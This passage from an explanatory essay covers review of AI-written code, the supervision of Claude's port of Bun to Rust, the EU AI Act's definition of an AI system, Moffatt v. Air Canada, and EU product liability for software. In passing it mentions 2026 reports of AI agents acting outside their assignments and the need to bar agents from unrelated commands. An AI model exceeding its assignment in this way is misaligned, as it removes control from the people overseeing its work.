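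Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,000 code repositories from AI developers and found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes 8.1 percentage points less often than other changes. The gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so a few very active contributors may explain it. None of these figures measures how many faults got through. Some unreviewed changes may have been trivial, and a person can approve code without taking it in, just as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without noticing what they were.

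### What the word "automation" leads people to expect

The port fits the usual definition of automation, a machine doing work that people would otherwise do. The term is useful here because it draws attention to what the task was, how reliably it was done and who is responsible for the result. Claude translated an existing program, so its success is weak evidence of whether it could have designed Bun. Its reliability on this job can be measured by counting faults, but the count could be very different for a program with few tests. Sumner decided to merge the code, and his team and their employer are responsible for it, whichever instance of Claude wrote a faulty line.

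But most people's idea of automation comes from machines that follow fixed rules, and someone who relied on that idea would have supervised the port badly. They would have assumed that code which compiled was a finished translation, and would not have thought to prohibit commands unrelated to translation. They might also have treated Claude as programmers treat a compiler, keeping the Zig as the real program and regenerating the Rust whenever the Zig changed. Each new run would have introduced different mistakes. Sumner's team instead retired the Zig code after version 1.3.14 and now maintains the Rust directly.

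## A European definition and an airline's chatbot: what the law makes of the difference

How Sumner supervised Claude depended partly on what kind of machine he thought it was. Similarly, a company's legal duties can depend on how its software is described. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, applies to software that meets its definition of an "AI system". It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those inside chatbots.

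### What makes software an "AI system"

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1), a single long sentence, into seven elements. The Commission published a draft in February 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines in July. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The last column of the table, which isn't from the Commission, applies each element to a payroll system whose rules people wrote out.

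| Element | The Commission's explanation | Payroll system |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on a computer of any kind, even a quantum or biological one | Yes |
| Designed for some level of autonomy | Produces outputs that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly | Arguably |
| May adapt after deployment | May go on learning in use, but doesn't have to | Not required |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Developers state a goal, or people can deduce one from its behaviour | Yes |
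| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Developers built it with machine learning or from encoded knowledge | No |
| Produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | The four types differ in how much people are involved | Arguably |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Affects objects, data or other software | Yes |

A payroll system meets or arguably meets every required element except inference, so it is mainly inference that separates AI systems from other software. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms this by calling the capability to infer a key characteristic of AI systems and excluding systems that only carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons".

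"Infer" here covers both producing an output from an input, which a payroll system also does, and deriving a model or an algorithm from data, which mostly happens while developers are building the system. The Commission gives language models as an example, because they learn from unlabelled text, so they clearly count as AI under the definition. C2Rust, which applies its developers' rules to C code, probably does not.

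The definition doesn't depend on how intelligent or humanlike a system is. A spam filter trained on labelled emails is an AI system. The Commission places a traditional chess program outside the definition, and the guidelines don't make that depend on how well it plays. ELIZA, with its hand-written rules, would probably fall outside it too, however human it seemed.

The definition also does not favour any of the three accounts of language models. The Commission notes that one can technically regard generated content as a sequence of predictions, which is close to the automation account. It also writes that a system that makes decisions automates work that people traditionally did using their own judgment. Someone who considers language models intelligent could agree with both statements.

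### Exceptions on both sides of the line

The line is much less clear for older software. Programmers built an early expert system for medical diagnosis by turning doctors' knowledge into rules, which the program applied to a patient's symptoms. The Commission counts such a system as AI, even though people supplied all of its knowledge, because it draws conclusions from that knowledge.

The traditional chess program does something similar. Its method, minimax, looks ahead through possible moves and replies and chooses the move with the best outcome if the opponent plays well. The Commission lists search among the techniques of AI but excludes this program because it follows predefined rules and doesn't learn from data. Elsewhere the Commission mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the expert systems it counts as AI.

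Some programs that do learn from data are outside the definition. The Commission's examples include a model that predicts traffic on a satellite network and one that approximates the behaviour of clouds to speed up a weather forecast. The Commission accepts that some excluded systems can infer, but says they do no more than "basic data processing". It suggests that many years of established use is one sign of this. That is a poor criterion for a distinction supposedly based on how software works, since how long people have used a method doesn't change how it works.

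The legal blog Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says that the guidelines' examples "appear to lack an obvious underlying logic". It attributes part of the problem to Recital 12, which it considers contradictory about rules written by people. The Commission says that no list can automatically settle whether a system meets the definition and that each system needs its own assessment. This leaves room for new technology, but a company with a borderline product can't be sure in advance whether the definition covers it.

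The vast majority of AI systems have no obligations under the Act, which limits how much the uncertainty matters. The duties depend mainly on what a system is for and how much harm it could do. The Act bans some uses, imposes strict requirements on high-risk ones, and requires transparency for a few others. In practice, regulators have to ask what a company is automating and whom it affects, much as Bender recommends, although the law uses the term "AI", which she wants to replace.

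The Act mainly sets duties that companies must meet before anything goes wrong, and leaves most questions about compensation to other laws. The EU had planned a separate directive on liability for AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

### A chatbot's answer about bereavement fares

A small Canadian case shows how a tribunal can decide on compensation without a law specific to AI. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of their ticket date.

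The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the website, where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after a trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for a refund within the 90 days. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them false or misleading information. The customer must also have reasonably relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result.

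Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but it didn't explain why. Rivers took this to suggest, in his words rather than the airline's, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission".

He rejected the argument because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether a customer read it on a fixed page or in a chat. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

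Rivers ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, which he calculated as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. (Two of his sums are off by $10 each, and the correct result from his figures is $670.88.) Interest and fees brought the total award to $812.02.

Rivers reached this decision without knowing how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The chatbot may have been a program with hand-written replies, since the conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The decision therefore isn't evidence that a tribunal examined a language model and found it to be an ordinary program. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the decision a small step from earlier law on liability for automated tools that people had programmed in advance.

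The case was also a weak test of the airline's position. An employee represented Air Canada, which gave no reasons for its main argument and didn't submit the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared company might argue that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly or warned customers to check the answers. But these arguments would be about whether the company had taken reasonable care, so they wouldn't depend on the chatbot being responsible for itself.

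### Software that can go on learning

Moffatt's claim required showing that the airline was careless. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to show this about the manufacturer under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853). The directive classes software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet, and treats the developer as its manufacturer. It covers operating systems and ordinary applications as well as AI systems, so a company can't avoid liability by arguing that its program is too simple to count as AI.

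A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court has to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after the product is on the market. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Reports of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their assignments describe both faults in the systems and choices by the agents. The phrase "unexpected behaviour" is broad enough to include both.

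A language model's parameters usually stay the same while people use it, but its developer may replace it with a new version. Under the directive, manufacturers of older kinds of product can often escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but a software manufacturer can't do so if the defect came from an update under its control.

Normally the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. This could be very hard with a language model, since even its developers can trace only part of what happens inside it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain the AI system's inner workings. The court must then presume the defect or the link, unless the company proves otherwise.

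The directive would not have covered a claim like Moffatt's, because it excludes purely financial loss. It covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose systems an AI agent had damaged would need another legal basis. The directive also doesn't treat information as a product, so if someone falls ill after following a chatbot's false medical advice, a court may have to decide whether the harm came from defective software or from information.

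It is also unclear how the law applies to defects in language models that nobody could have discovered. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to reveal the defect, though member states may remove this defence for certain products. The developer of a language model might argue that nobody could have predicted a particular failure. The injured person could reply that developers know their models can behave unexpectedly and remain liable for designing them that way. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

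The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. Member states had until that date to write it into national law. As of June 2026, only Hungary had done so and ten others had published drafts, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* by the law firm Jones Day. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, notes that Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December. The UK may follow the EU. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products, but any change would come after the commission's final report, due in late 2027.

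### Would an intelligent chatbot have changed the result?

Proving that its chatbot was as intelligent as a good employee would hardly have helped Air Canada, because employers are generally liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work. If the chatbot had been a list of stored replies, the airline would also have been liable for it, as for any other page on its site. The airline's argument covered human representatives as well as the chatbot, so it didn't depend on the chatbot being intelligent.

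Intelligence doesn't make something a separate legal entity either. Air Canada is one because the law allows companies to own property, make contracts and be sued, although a company has no mind apart from the people who run it. The chatbot had no money to refund Moffatt. Lawmakers could give software a similar legal status, and require someone to insure it, without deciding whether it thinks.

Who is responsible for a system is therefore a separate question from how it works, and calling the system automation or intelligence doesn't settle whether its owner is liable. The EU's lawmakers use the term "artificial intelligence" and still hold developers liable. This is some evidence against the worry that the term obscures responsibility, although careful legal drafting may influence the public less than advertising does.

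How a system works can still affect what its owner has to do. An airline can proofread a fixed page, but not every answer a language model might give. Reasonable care would probably include testing the chatbot with many differently worded questions, comparing its answers with the airline's policy, and checking real conversations afterwards. A manager who thought of the chatbot as a list of approved replies might do none of this.

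The mechanism also matters when several companies contribute to a product. Suppose one company develops a language model, another builds it into a device, and the device injures someone. Under the directive, the injured person can claim from the device's maker and, if the model was defective, also from its developer. Each may have to pay the full amount, so the victim can claim from the device's maker without first finding out whether the model or the harness caused the injury. The companies can then dispute how to split the cost, and they may well need to know which part failed and why to settle it.
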